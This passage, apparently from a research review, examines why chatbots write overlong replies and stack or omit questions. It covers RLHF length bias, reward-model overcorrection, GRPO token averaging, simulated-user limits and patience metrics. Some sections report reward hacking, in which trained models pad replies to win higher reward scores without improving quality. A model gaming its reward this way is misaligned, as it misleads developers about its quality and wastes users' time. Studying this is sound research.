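A more informative approach is to compare how often users leave without replying after a turn with one question and after a turn with three. A higher rate for three would suggest that extra questions drive users away, but chatbots may ask more at points when people are most likely to leave anyway, such as the start. Only random assignment removes that problem. Even then, shorter replies also arrive sooner, and faster answers kept more people talking in *Worth the Wait*, so part of the benefit of shorter replies may come from speed.

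**Unanswered questions** are a more direct measure of the behaviour that stacked questions are supposed to cause. The measure is the share of questions that the user's next message leaves unanswered, and it depends on the counting rule as much as questions per turn does. In the sleep exchange, the patient wrote only that their sleep quality was poor. That leaves nothing unanswered if we count question marks, but two of four items if we count them separately, because the patient never said whether they had trouble falling asleep or woke too early. The chatbot went on to diet without returning to either. Zhang and colleagues report that their participants often answered only the first part of a stacked question, but don't say how often.

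A user who skips a question hasn't necessarily lost patience. They may have forgotten it by the end of a long answer, thought it didn't apply, or preferred not to discuss it. Recording the position of each skipped question helps distinguish between these reasons. If people skip a question about alcohol wherever it appears, the subject is probably the reason. If they answer it when it comes alone but skip it when it comes third, they are probably skipping it because several questions were asked at once.

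**Shrinking replies** are easy for software to measure in any log, but the cause is often a change in the questions rather than lost patience. Interviews tend to open with questions like "What brings you in today?" and end with yes-or-no items, so a user's answers could shrink from thirty words to three even if the user never tired. A study can control for this by asking the same question early for half of the users and late for the other half, then comparing the length of the answers to that question alone.

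Length can also stay the same while effort falls. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the median answer was 18.4 words in one phase and 18.6 in the other. A chatbot conducted the interviews in one phase and a human in the other, and one participant said they hadn't felt the need to go deeper with the chatbot. The two interviews covered different subjects, so the similar lengths don't fairly compare the interviewers, but they are a good reason not to treat a steady word count as a sign of steady engagement.

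**Repeated requests** suggest that a reply didn't meet the user's need, perhaps because the answer was hard to find. Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, searched for them in more than 84,000 conversations about money and health. Their program reduces each user message to its content words and compares it with each of the user's earlier messages in the conversation. It marks the message as a repeat if the highest of three similarity scores is at least 0.72.

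One of the three scores is the number of content words two messages share divided by the number of distinct content words across both. Suppose a user asks, "How do I claim the dependent care tax credit?" and later, "Claim dependent care credit?" The messages share four of five content words, which scores 0.8 and counts as a repeat. "Is the dependent care credit refundable?" shares three of six with the original and scores 0.5. Its best score on the other two measures is about 0.67, so the rule correctly treats it as a new question. But the rule misses a repeat such as "what was that childcare thing again", which shares no content words with the original.

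Wang and colleagues took two precautions worth copying. They measured the chatbot's replies only up to the user's first repeated request, so that later replies couldn't affect the result, and they accounted statistically for the same person contributing many conversations. They also trained a separate classifier to distinguish messages such as "I don't get your answer" from questions about the subject. They call both repeated requests and these messages indirect signs of lost patience. A person can repeat a request because the answer was wrong, or because they want another version of it, without losing patience.

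**Ratings** are the only sign of lost patience that can include the user's own reason, if the operator asks for one. A general score out of five won't do, because it mixes patience with everything else. The questions that Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* are much better for this purpose. After each test conversation with a customer-service chatbot, they asked people separately about the amount of questions, the effort of answering and whether they would use the chatbot again.

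People who leave early seldom stay to fill in a survey. On compar:IA, the French site where visitors compare two models, they voted in 36% of conversations and reacted to an individual message in 13%. Votes between two replies also miss any problem the replies share, such as both being 600 words long, because one of them still gets the vote.

Ratings also depend on how a reply appears on screen. The site sometimes showed a stored answer almost at once instead of letting it appear gradually, and *Worth the Wait* compares votes on identical texts shown both ways. The same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once, and voters more often called it superficial when it appeared at once. An operator who tests shorter replies should therefore display all replies the same way, or the ratings may reflect the display rather than the length.

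### Why simulated users can't stand in for real ones

Developers often test chatbots on simulated users, which are language models prompted to play a customer or a patient. Simulated users are cheap and work well for measuring what the chatbot does. For example, developers can run a thousand simulated conversations to check whether a new system prompt has raised the number of questions per turn.

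Simulated users can't show whether people will put up with long replies and several questions per turn. Real users have other things to do and find reading tiring. A simulated user keeps writing because its prompt tells it to play the part until the task is finished, and a 400-word reply doesn't tire it. If a developer instructs it to leave after five questions, it will leave after about five, so the result only reflects the developer's guess about users' patience.

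Short replies and unanswered questions also aren't signs of lost patience when a simulated user's instructions produce them. The simulated patient in Liao and colleagues' study was told to reply in under 15 words and give one point of information per round, so its replies were short and it would leave most questions unanswered if asked several at once. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) describes a system that asks questions to fill gaps in medical records, tested with a simulated answerer limited to five words. Over 12,487 turns, its median answer was four words, close to the limit, in every type of task, although the questions were twice as long in one type as in another.

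Zhou and colleagues had 451 people and 31 simulators carry out the same 165 customer-service tasks with the same chatbot. Short messages made up 29% of the people's turns and 1% of GPT-4o's. The people were ruder than the simulators, gave less information at the start and complained more when things went wrong. The chatbot completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. GPT-5.1 rated the conversations more favorably than the people in them did, including on whether they would use the chatbot again.

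One way to make simulated customers more realistic is to describe real customers' behavior in the prompt. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. Some features moved closer to the human ones, but the overall resemblance score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. They rightly treat this as a small first attempt, but it suggests that impatience is hard to add by instruction. Simulators also volunteer so much at the start that a chatbot may have less to ask them than it would ask a real customer, so even its questions per turn should be checked on some human conversations.

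### How many users a test needs

The best test of patience is to assign real users at random to two versions of a chatbot and compare how many abandon the conversation. Such tests need more people than most published studies have had. An operator might, for example, want to test whether asking fewer questions per turn reduces the share of users who abandon the conversation from 20% to 15%.

Two conventions set the size of the test. The operator accepts a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, which corresponds to a value of 1.96 in the formula. They also want an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real, known as 80% power, which corresponds to 0.84. With abandonment rates p₁ and p₂ and their average p, the number of users in each group is

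n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.20, p₂ is 0.15 and p is 0.175. The first square root is 0.537 and the second is 0.536, so the bracket is about 1.504 and its square is about 2.263. Dividing that by 0.05² (0.0025) gives about 905.4, which rounds up to 906 users per group, or 1,812 in all. If abandonment falls from 20% to 15% as hoped, about 181 people will abandon the old version and 136 the new one.

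The formula divides by the square of the difference between the two rates, so smaller improvements take many more users to detect. Detecting a drop from 20% to 17.5%, which is half the improvement, takes about 3,826 users per group, more than four times as many. By comparison, the psychiatric study had 14 participants.

The 906 are separate people. Anyone who returns for several conversations should get the same version each time, and the analysis should treat those conversations as one person's. The count must include everyone who started, even those who left after the first message.

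## Why chat models write long replies

Most of the excess length in chatbots' replies probably comes from RLHF, which trains models on raters' choices between replies. If raters even slightly prefer longer replies, training can turn that preference into a near-constant habit. Models also pad when they are unsure of an answer, and one common training algorithm penalises long wrong answers less than short ones. Some replies are long because the request requires it.

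### The arithmetic of a slight preference

Developers usually fit a reward model to raters' choices with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that converts choices between pairs into scores. If r(x, y) is the score of reply y to request x, the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) ÷ [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

Dividing this by the probability of the opposite choice gives the odds, which equal exp(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)). The difference between the two scores is therefore the natural logarithm of the odds.

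Suppose raters mildly prefer longer replies, picking the longer of two equally good replies 60% of the time. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so a reward model that fits these choices exactly scores the longer reply higher by ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405.

If developers then trained the chat model on these scores alone, it could drift towards any text that happened to score well, including gibberish, so they subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The reference is usually the same chat model as it stood before RLHF. Training maximises

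average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the known solution to this problem:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) ÷ β)

Here π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the reference model writes reply y, π*(y | x) is the probability after ideal training, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Ideal training multiplies each reply's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reply's score.

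The odds of writing the longer of the two equally good replies rise by a factor of exp(0.405 ÷ β). At β = 0.1 that is exp(4.05), or about 58. The table shows the result at other values of β for a reference model that writes each reply half the time.

| β | Rise in the odds of the longer reply | Share of longer replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5-fold | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25-fold | 69% |
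| 0.1 | 58-fold | 98.3% |
| 0.05 | 3,325-fold | 99.97% |

At β = 1 the model reproduces the raters' 60/40 split, and at lower values it exaggerates that split. At β = 0.1, the model would write the long reply 86.5% of the time even if the reference model wrote the short one 90% of the time.

Developers have good reason to want this exaggeration. If 60% of raters prefer a correct reply to a subtly wrong one, the model should write the correct reply nearly always, not 60% of the time. But the formula multiplies every preference in the same way, whether raters chose a reply for its accuracy or its length.

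The 58-fold figure is an illustration, not a prediction for any real chatbot, because training usually stops before it reaches the ideal solution. β also means little without the scale of the scores. Lamparth and colleagues point out that multiplying every score by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. Two developers who both report β = 0.1 may therefore be applying very different amounts of pressure.

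The 60% is realistic, though. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that the preferred reply was the longer one in 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of pairs in three collections of preference data. At β = 0.1, preferences of that size would raise the odds of the longer reply about 10-fold, 49-fold and 214-fold. Some of the longer replies were presumably also better, so the percentages overstate the preference for length alone.

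### How much of the gain from RLHF was length

Singhal and colleagues studied what RLHF improves when it raises models' scores. They trained instruction-tuned models with 7 billion parameters on each of three preference datasets, using PPO, then the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. WebGPT contains people's choices between answers to general questions. Stack contains technical answers ranked by the votes of a website's users. In RLCD, a model followed instructions to write both the better and the worse replies, so no human rater chose the labels.

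| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer reply was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between score and length, same request | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average reply before RLHF (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average reply after RLHF (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the gain in score that remained at equal length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate over the starting model, ordinary reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
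| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The fifth row comes from sorting replies into groups spanning 20 tokens and comparing scores before and after training within each group. On WebGPT, only 2% of the gain remained. The trained model's replies to general questions scored higher because they were longer, while replies of the same length scored about the same as before. The 2% is uncertain because few replies from the two models had similar lengths, but in a rerun with a stronger KL penalty, the lengths were closer and the figure was still only 15%.

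They then threw the reward model away and rewarded length alone. The replacement score was

R = 1 − |length ÷ L − 1|

where L is a target length, 156 tokens for WebGPT. A reply of 156 tokens scores 1, one of 78 tokens scores 0.5, and the content makes no difference. Training on this score beat the starting model about as often as training on the real reward model did. With 500 test requests per collection, the differences of one or two points between the bottom two rows of the table are well within chance.

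This experiment shows that a reward containing no information about quality is enough to produce the gains that the usual test could detect. It doesn't show that people would have been equally pleased, because the judges were simulated raters built on OpenAI's models, which may favour length. But length alone didn't determine their ratings. The researchers also took the longest of eight replies from the starting model. On WebGPT, those replies averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while replies from the model trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Training for length must have changed something else too, possibly because of the KL penalty. A model that has to write more while staying close to normal text can't just repeat itself, so it may add description instead.

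The reward models exaggerated the raters' preference for longer replies before the chat model's training began. On WebGPT, raters favoured the longer reply in only 55.7% of pairs, yet the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72 across replies to the same request. Singhal and colleagues traced this to how the reward model learned. On most pairs, it never became confident of the right answer. Where it did, raters had mostly preferred the longer reply, and most of its confident mistakes came from favouring the longer reply. A reward model that can't detect accuracy well will rely heavily on length, which is easier to detect and helps a little on almost every pair.

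Uneven data can be the main cause of the length bias in one dataset and a minor cause in another. If the raters' preference were the whole cause, balancing the data so that longer and shorter replies win equally often should remove the bias. It did on Stack, where the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.55 to −0.09, and a chat model trained on the balanced data wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than before RLHF. On RLCD, the correlation barely moved, from 0.67 to 0.62. On WebGPT, it disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy also dropped to 52.6%, close to chance.

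Training against a reward model can also make replies longer than any the raters saw. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways in which models earn high scores without doing what their developers wanted. It explains that strong optimisation pushes a model towards kinds of text that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the reward model's scores are least reliable. The lengths in Singhal's study fit this account. The average rose from 169 tokens in the rated replies to 230 in the trained model's replies for WebGPT, from 236 to 257 for Stack, and from 45 to 94 for RLCD.

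### Changing the reward model and the penalty

In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) kept the starting model and the training method the same and changed the reward model. They used Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations with a preferred and a rejected reply. With an ordinary reward model, the average reply from Alpaca, the starting model, grew from 513 to 689 (probably characters, since replies were limited to 512 tokens). With a reward model designed to ignore length, it grew to 586. The reward model's length bias therefore accounts for about 100 of the 176 added characters. The rest may be useful detail, or bias that the redesign failed to remove. When people compared replies from the two trained models, they slightly preferred the model with shorter replies, which won 57% of comparisons, counting each tie as half a win.

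A weak correlation between a reward model's scores and reply length doesn't rule out long replies, so checking that correlation isn't enough. Of the three model families they tested, Alpaca's ordinary reward model had the weakest correlation, 0.18, but Alpaca's replies grew the most, by 34%. BLOOMZ's had the strongest, 0.39, and its replies grew by 2%. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern.

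A smaller experiment on summarising online posts tested the effect of the KL penalty alone. Summaries averaged 51 in length with the penalty (β = 0.05) and 220 without it (β = 0). GPT-4 preferred the shorter summaries in 58% of comparisons.

### When a model does the rating

Developers increasingly use a language model instead of human raters because it costs far less. For *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) paid about $0.05 per comparison by a model, and they cite about $0.75 for one by a person. If the rating model scores long replies higher than people do, the reward model is trained on data with a stronger bias toward length.

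They tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4. In one experiment they generated 100 answers to each of three creative requests, such as a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, and had GPT-4 choose the better answer from pairs. GPT-4 judged each pair twice with the order reversed, and a contradictory result counted as a draw. It tended to choose the longer answer, and nearly always did when the difference in length was large. The researchers acknowledge that this can't establish a bias, because the longer answers may have been better.

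Their second experiment used human choices from HH-RLHF as the standard. GPT-4 usually agreed with people who had chosen the longer reply and often disagreed with people who had chosen the shorter one. They measured the bias by comparing those two rates of agreement, with 0 meaning the rates were equal. The bias was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5. This measure leaves out any bias that people and models share, and the people in HH-RLHF also leaned towards longer replies.

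Both of those models are now obsolete, but other work supports the same conclusion. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) reports that adjusting AlpacaEval, an automatic chatbot ranking, for length raised its agreement with a ranking based on human votes from 0.94 to 0.98. This improvement implies that the automatic judge rewarded length more than the voters did. A developer who relies on such a judge without adjusting for length may mistake a wordier model for a better one and release it.

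### Newer reward models and the direction of their bias

Developers of reward models have known about length bias for years, and some now select their training data to remove it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether this had worked, using one older reward model based on DeBERTa and four newer ones that rank at or near the top of a public leaderboard.

Their main test used school mathematics problems, where an answer can be lengthened without changing whether it is correct. Each problem had a correct solution (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words), and a padded version of the correct one (477 words), written by a language model told to add explanation and keep the same answer. They measured how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. An unbiased reward model would do so equally often with the plain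 and padded versions. The last column of the table comes from a separate test on open-ended requests.

| Reward model | Plain correct solution | Padded correct solution | Padded, after Fein's correction | Correlation of score with length, same open-ended request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% | +0.17 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% | +0.09 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% | +0.07 |
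| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% | −0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% | +0.13 |

DeBERTa has the familiar bias toward long replies. It picks a correct solution over an incorrect one no more often than chance, but when the correct one is padded, it wins 84% of the time. All four newer models do the opposite, choosing the wrong answer more often when the right one is wordy. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy falls by 25 points. Fein and colleagues interpret this as overcorrection, in which an attempt to remove the preference for long replies left a preference for short ones.

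That reading is plausible, but the padding may also have made the solutions worse. The researchers report checking the original solutions for correctness, but not the padded versions. A fairly small model wrote the padding, and if it introduced errors or confusion, a good reward model should have given the solution a lower score. The experiment was designed to keep the final answer the same, but nearly tripling the number of words also changes the quality of the writing.

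The correction works inside the reward model. Before a reward model produces its score, it represents the request and reply as a long list of numbers, h. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists over padded correct solutions and again over plain ones, took the difference between the two averages, and scaled it to length 1. The result, p, is a direction that corresponds roughly to wordiness. They then removed that component from every new reply:

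h_corrected = h − (p · h) p

The term p · h measures how far h extends in the wordy direction, and subtracting that amount of p from h reduces this extent to zero. The final layer of the reward model then calculates the score from what is left. The correction required no retraining and brought three of the newer models most of the way back to their accuracy on plain solutions, although the small gain for Skywork-Llama-8B could be chance. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. DeBERTa lost all of its apparent skill, which confirms that its 84% came from length.

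Current reward models do not seem to push chatbots towards brevity in general, judging by the last column of the table. For these figures, Fein and colleagues had a model write 64 replies to each of several hundred everyday requests and correlated score with length among replies to the same request. The three Skywork models tended to give longer replies slightly higher scores, and only the AllenAI model tended to score shorter ones higher. A reward model can evidently give a lower score to a padded solution to a sum and still give a higher score to a longer answer to an open question. This may be because padding adds no content, whereas a longer answer to an open question usually adds a point or an example that someone might want.

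Comparing replies to the same request matters here because some requests need longer answers than others, and pooling replies across requests mixes that difference with bias. When Fein and colleagues pooled replies to many requests, the correlation was much higher for the newer models, between 0.27 and 0.47, with the AllenAI model at 0.37.

### What a slight preference does in a 2026 training run

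Even a reward model with a correlation of 0.13 can double the length of a chatbot's replies. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained two chat models with the reward model in the table's last row, Skywork-Llama-8B, which penalised padding in mathematics. They used GRPO, a newer algorithm that samples a group of replies to each request and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On a set of hard user requests called Arena-Hard-Auto, the average reply from one of the models, Qwen3-8B, grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens.

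The longer replies did score higher with the automatic judge, 90.6 against 77.2. But when the researchers repeated the training with a reward that shrinks as a reply grows relative to others in its group, the model scored 92.8 with replies of 1,178 tokens, almost exactly the original length. The extra thousand or so tokens had therefore not improved the score from this judge. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, ordinary training lowered the score on another test, AlpacaEval, from 40.1 to 33.9, while replies grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens.

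This is the best recent evidence from a complete training run, rather than from arithmetic, that a slight preference still becomes a strong tendency. But it covers only open models and a public reward model. The companies behind the most widely used chatbots don't publish their reward models, so outsiders can't check whether those have the old bias, the reverse, or a mixture of both.

### A penalty that long answers dilute

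Some of the growth may come from the algorithm rather than the reward. The standard form of GRPO averages each reply's reward or penalty over its tokens. If a wrong answer receives a penalty of 1, each token's share is 0.01 in a 100-token answer but only 0.0025 in a 400-token answer. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, which favours longer replies when the model is wrong. The same averaging favours short correct answers, since each of their tokens receives a larger share of the reward.

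*R²PO* (2026) reports lengths that fit this pattern. On 100 mathematics problems, incorrect answers grew from an average of 281 to 295 tokens early in GRPO training, while correct answers stayed at 212. This is weak evidence, because the increase is only 14 tokens and was measured on whichever of the 100 problems the model got wrong. But a reward that favoured length wouldn't easily explain the increase, because it should have lengthened the correct answers too. The cause of the doubling in Li's runs is less clear, because they combined GRPO with a reward model that mildly favours length, and either could have contributed.

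### Padding when the model is unsure

Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, found that language models talk around answers they don't know, much as people often do, and named this verbosity compensation. They gave 14 models questions whose correct answers were at most three tokens long, and told the models to answer as concisely as possible, in a single phrase if they could. They counted any answer longer than three tokens as verbose.

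GPT-4o gave verbose answers 29% of the time on average, ranging from 15% on one set of questions to 50% on another. The least verbose model, Llama 3 70B, gave them 14% of the time. Some of these answers avoided the question. One model was asked for the size of a dataset and replied that it was very large, when the answer was 3,029. Other answers listed several possibilities, perhaps because that made it more likely that one was right. A model asked what costumes some teenagers had to wear listed a pig, a donkey and a rabbit.

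The verbose answers were also less accurate on average. Zhang, Das and Zhang scored each answer by the share of the correct answer's words it contained, which if anything favors longer answers. Concise answers still scored 12 points higher on average across all models and question sets. The gap was 15.5 points for GPT-4o, so better models have this problem too. Verbose answers did better in a few combinations of model and question set. The researchers also examined uncertainty in four models and found that it was greater for longer answers.

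One explanation for long replies is based on how models write, one token at a time. When a model is confident, the first word of the answer has a high probability, and the reply can end soon after it. When the model isn't confident, the probability is spread over many words, and a safe opening, such as a restatement of the question, may be the most likely. Such an opening can't stand alone as a sentence, so the model has to keep writing.

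Because the study compares answers from the same model under the same instruction, differences in training can't explain why a model is brief on one question and wordy on the next. But the study can't separate uncertainty from difficulty. Harder questions may both make a model less certain and invite longer answers, and the researchers didn't vary a model's certainty about the same question to see whether the length changed. The extra length is also small. A six-token answer where three would do has far less excess than the dishwasher reply, which had 77 unnecessary words. Uncertainty probably explains hedges and lists of alternatives better than it explains four paragraphs on a question the model can answer with high certainty.

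A model can also be unsure what the user wants. This could explain why several models gave long replies to vague prompts in YapBench, but Zhang, Das and Zhang asked only clear questions.

### Raters who never send the next message

A rater who compares two replies about a leaking dishwasher usually doesn't have the problem themselves. They don't have to find the one useful sentence while fixing a leak, or look up the model number. They also don't know which fault the imagined user has, so a reply that lists four causes seems safer than a reply that names one. The longer reply takes them perhaps ten seconds to read, and they only have to read it once.

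Training also doesn't account for how a reply affects the rest of the conversation. In the usual formulation, which Lamparth and colleagues set out, the requests come from a fixed collection and the reward depends only on a request and the reply to it. A request may include earlier turns of a conversation, but the conversation ends with the model's reply, so the reward doesn't change if a long reply would lead a user to skip a question or leave.

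None of the experiments above isolates this cause, and evidence from HH-RLHF counts against it. Anthropic had people chat with a model and choose between two replies at each turn, so many of those raters continued the conversation after choosing, yet they still leaned towards longer replies. However, they were paid to stay, and probably few of them had a real problem to solve. A proper test would have people with their own problems choose between replies, some immediately and others only after finishing the task.

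### Requests that need detail

Raters sometimes choose the longer reply because it is better. When Singhal and colleagues compared replies of equal length to Stack's technical questions, about half the gain in score remained, so the reward model's scores depended on more than length. The starting model's replies were also already close to the maximum length, which left less to gain by writing more. GPT-5's long medical answers were also the most accurate in *ThReadMed-QA*.

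Li's runs allow a rough estimate of how much of the added length was useful. On Arena-Hard-Auto, ordinary training lengthened Qwen3-4B's replies from 1,139 to 2,374 tokens and raised its score to 85.8. Training with the length-adjusted reward reached 85.9 with 1,377 tokens. So about 240 of the 1,235 extra tokens, or 19%, were enough for the full improvement. For Qwen3-8B the share was under 1%. These are hard requests, many of which deserve a full answer, so the share would presumably be lower for simple factual questions.

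Detailed requests may also lengthen the replies to simple ones. If a reward model is trained on thousands of technical questions for which raters tended to prefer fuller answers, little in that training would limit the preference to technical questions. If the reward model favors fuller answers to every request, the chat model will learn to explain a one-line command in three paragraphs, even though no rater ever preferred that. Testing this would require training one reward model only on requests that need detail and another only on requests that don't, then comparing the chat models that result.

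## Why chat models ask several questions at once, or none

A chat model usually answers an ordinary request without asking anything, even when the request is vague. When told to interview someone, the same model often asks two or more questions in a turn. Both behaviors could come from the model trying to finish the job in a single message. Raters and reward models mostly score one reply at a time, so training gives a model little reason to leave anything for the next turn. Experiments support this explanation fairly well for the lack of questions. It is still an inference for the tendency to ask several at once, which is partly due to lists of topics in system prompts.

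### How rarely models ask

In *Asking Forever*, Coalson, Fang and Hong (2026) counted how many turns four open models, with 3 to 22 billion parameters, took to complete a request. After each turn, a larger model judged whether the reply covered everything the user had asked for and, if it didn't, wrote the simulated user's next message. On everyday instructions and school mathematics problems, every unmodified model averaged 1.0 or 1.1 turns, so they almost never delayed an answer to ask a question. However, a mathematics problem normally includes everything needed to solve it, so a good model should take only one turn.

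Many real requests leave out something that a good answer depends on. In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) had a language model classify 600 requests from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations. It marked more than 23% as incomplete in this way. One user, for example, asked why a friend barely talks to them anymore. People didn't check these labels, so the percentage is rough.

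GPT-4 answered most such requests directly. It asked a question or hedged (gave several answers for different circumstances) somewhat more often when more information was missing, but direct answers remained by far the most common. In a related test on film recommendations, its direct answers to the vaguest requests were longer than its hedged replies or clarifying questions, because it added explanations or listed more films. Some replies may therefore be too long because the model adds material instead of asking a question.

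In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) compared what GPT-3.5 and people wrote at the same points in 300 conversations, 100 each from emotional support, language teaching and persuasion. They gave GPT-3.5 the conversation up to each message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, and had it write that message instead. GPT-4 then labelled both versions, separating clarifying questions from follow-up questions, which ask for more about what the other person said. When a student explained that she was leader of her class, "like the president or mayor", the teacher asked a clarifying question, "Oh, like a head girl?", while GPT-3.5 congratulated her.

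| Share of messages | Follow-up, people | Follow-up, GPT-3.5 | Clarifying, people | Clarifying, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 27.9% | 10.8% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Language teaching | 12.0% | 11.6% | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| Persuasion | 8.2% | 1.7% | 0.3% | 0% |

Shaikh and colleagues found that models are, on average, 77.5% less likely than people to perform these acts, but that average includes plain acknowledgements such as "I see". It also obscures the result for teaching conversations, where GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions about as often as the teachers did. They report an average fall of 64% for follow-ups, but the rates in the table imply about 48%. The result for clarifying questions is clearer because GPT-3.5 asked almost none, although people didn't ask many either.

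These are old models, and the newer evidence is mixed. Borisov and colleagues found that gpt-5.2, given only "42", guessed at a meaning and invited a correction. Shopping and travel assistants, however, have begun to ask questions before they recommend anything.

### What happens when a prompt calls for questions

Herlihy and colleagues also tried a prompt that told GPT-4 to ask about important details if they were missing, and otherwise to answer. This made GPT-4 adjust its response to how much was missing. When requests left out the most, it tended to "interrogate", which they define as asking more than three questions in one reply. When less was missing, it moved towards asking three or fewer, and then towards answering directly.

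Shaikh and colleagues saw a similar overshoot when they told GPT-3.5 to ask clarifying and follow-up questions in the emotional support conversations. The share of its messages with a follow-up question rose from 11% to 42%, compared with 28% for people. Its agreement with people about when to ask a follow-up rose from 0.12 to 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers considered this gain minimal, but it seems larger than that because two people reached only 0.36. For clarifying questions, agreement stayed around zero. The researchers gave each message a single label, so their figures can't show whether GPT-3.5 also asked several questions in one message.

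In *Developing Effective Educational Chatbots with ChatGPT prompts*, Koyuturk, Yavari and colleagues (2023) played the student while testing prompts for a chatbot that would teach students about social media. One prompt told ChatGPT to explain the harms of social media, behave like a teacher and ask one question at a time, but the tester noted, "I didn't expect to see 10 questions in a row".

The note doesn't include a transcript. In a logged run of the same prompt, ChatGPT covered one harm per turn but asked two questions in each of its first four turns, such as whether the user had ever felt addicted to social media and how this had affected their daily life. It asked none in the fifth turn, so the average was 1.6 questions per turn. A similar prompt, without the rule about one question at a time, produced seven numbered questions in one message, but ChatGPT used them as headings, each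 followed by a paragraph of explanation, and the user had nothing to answer. The ten questions in a row may have been headings too.

In other runs, ChatGPT asked a question, invented the student's answer, praised it and moved to the next topic, finishing a three-topic lesson in one message. In one case, adding a blank line to the end of a working prompt caused this. Koyuturk and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning had favoured long replies over conversation. Another possible cause is that the model failed to end its turn and continued the dialogue as it would any other text.

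A chatbot can also ask too many questions per turn and still ask too few follow-up questions. In the student interviews by Zhang and colleagues, the voice chatbot asked several questions at once in 66 turns, but asked a single question seeking an example or more detail about what the participant had said in only 21. The true number of such probes is probably higher, because the researchers put every turn with several questions in the first category, whatever the questions were for. Still, the chatbot mostly moved through its outline. Questions about the outline could be prepared in advance, whereas a probe depends on the participant's answer.

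### What single-message ratings reward

Herlihy and colleagues suggest two ways in which rating single replies discourages questions. Raters don't know what the user wanted, so they can't tell when a confident answer is wrong for that user. They also don't see the better answer that a question would have led to. In their film test, they scored each recommendation by the fraction of four possible preferences it satisfied. Suppose a user has four preferences but states only one. An immediate recommendation might satisfy that one and, by luck, one more, scoring 0.5. A clarifying question scores 0 because it recommends nothing, but the recommendation after it might satisfy all four preferences and score 1. A rater would prefer the guess after seeing only the first message, but the question after seeing the whole conversation. In the actual test, conversations that began with clarifying questions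 did end in better recommendations, especially when the request was very vague. But the simulated user always answered, which favours asking.

The same reasoning could explain stacking in interviews. If a clinic needs eight facts, a message with eight questions could collect them all, while a single question can collect only one. A rater who never sees the patient's reply might well judge the longer list more thorough. Herlihy and colleagues didn't extend their argument to this case, and none of these studies asked raters to choose between an interviewer's message with one question and a message with several.

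Shaikh and colleagues tested how training affects whether and when a model asks questions. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open model, first on example conversations and then on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, and checked it ten times during each stage. The example conversations had no clear effect on whether it asked at the same points as people. The more it trained on preferences, the less its timing matched people's, with correlations of −0.70 for follow-ups and −0.78 for clarifying questions. The share of messages with a follow-up fell from 20% to 16%, a difference small enough to be chance. Models that other researchers had trained on human preferences showed similar losses.

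The preference data are a likely reason. In UltraFeedback, the synthetic dataset used in the study, 13.8% of preferred replies contained a question, against 18.4% of rejected ones. If questions appeared independently in the two replies of a pair, a reply with a question would be preferred to one without about 42% of the time, which is odds of 0.71. By the formula behind length bias, ideal training at β = 0.1 would raise those odds to the tenth power, making a reply with a question about 30 times less likely relative to one without. Mistral's follow-up questions fell by much less. The replies with questions may also have been worse in other ways, so the gap doesn't prove that the questions led to their rejection.

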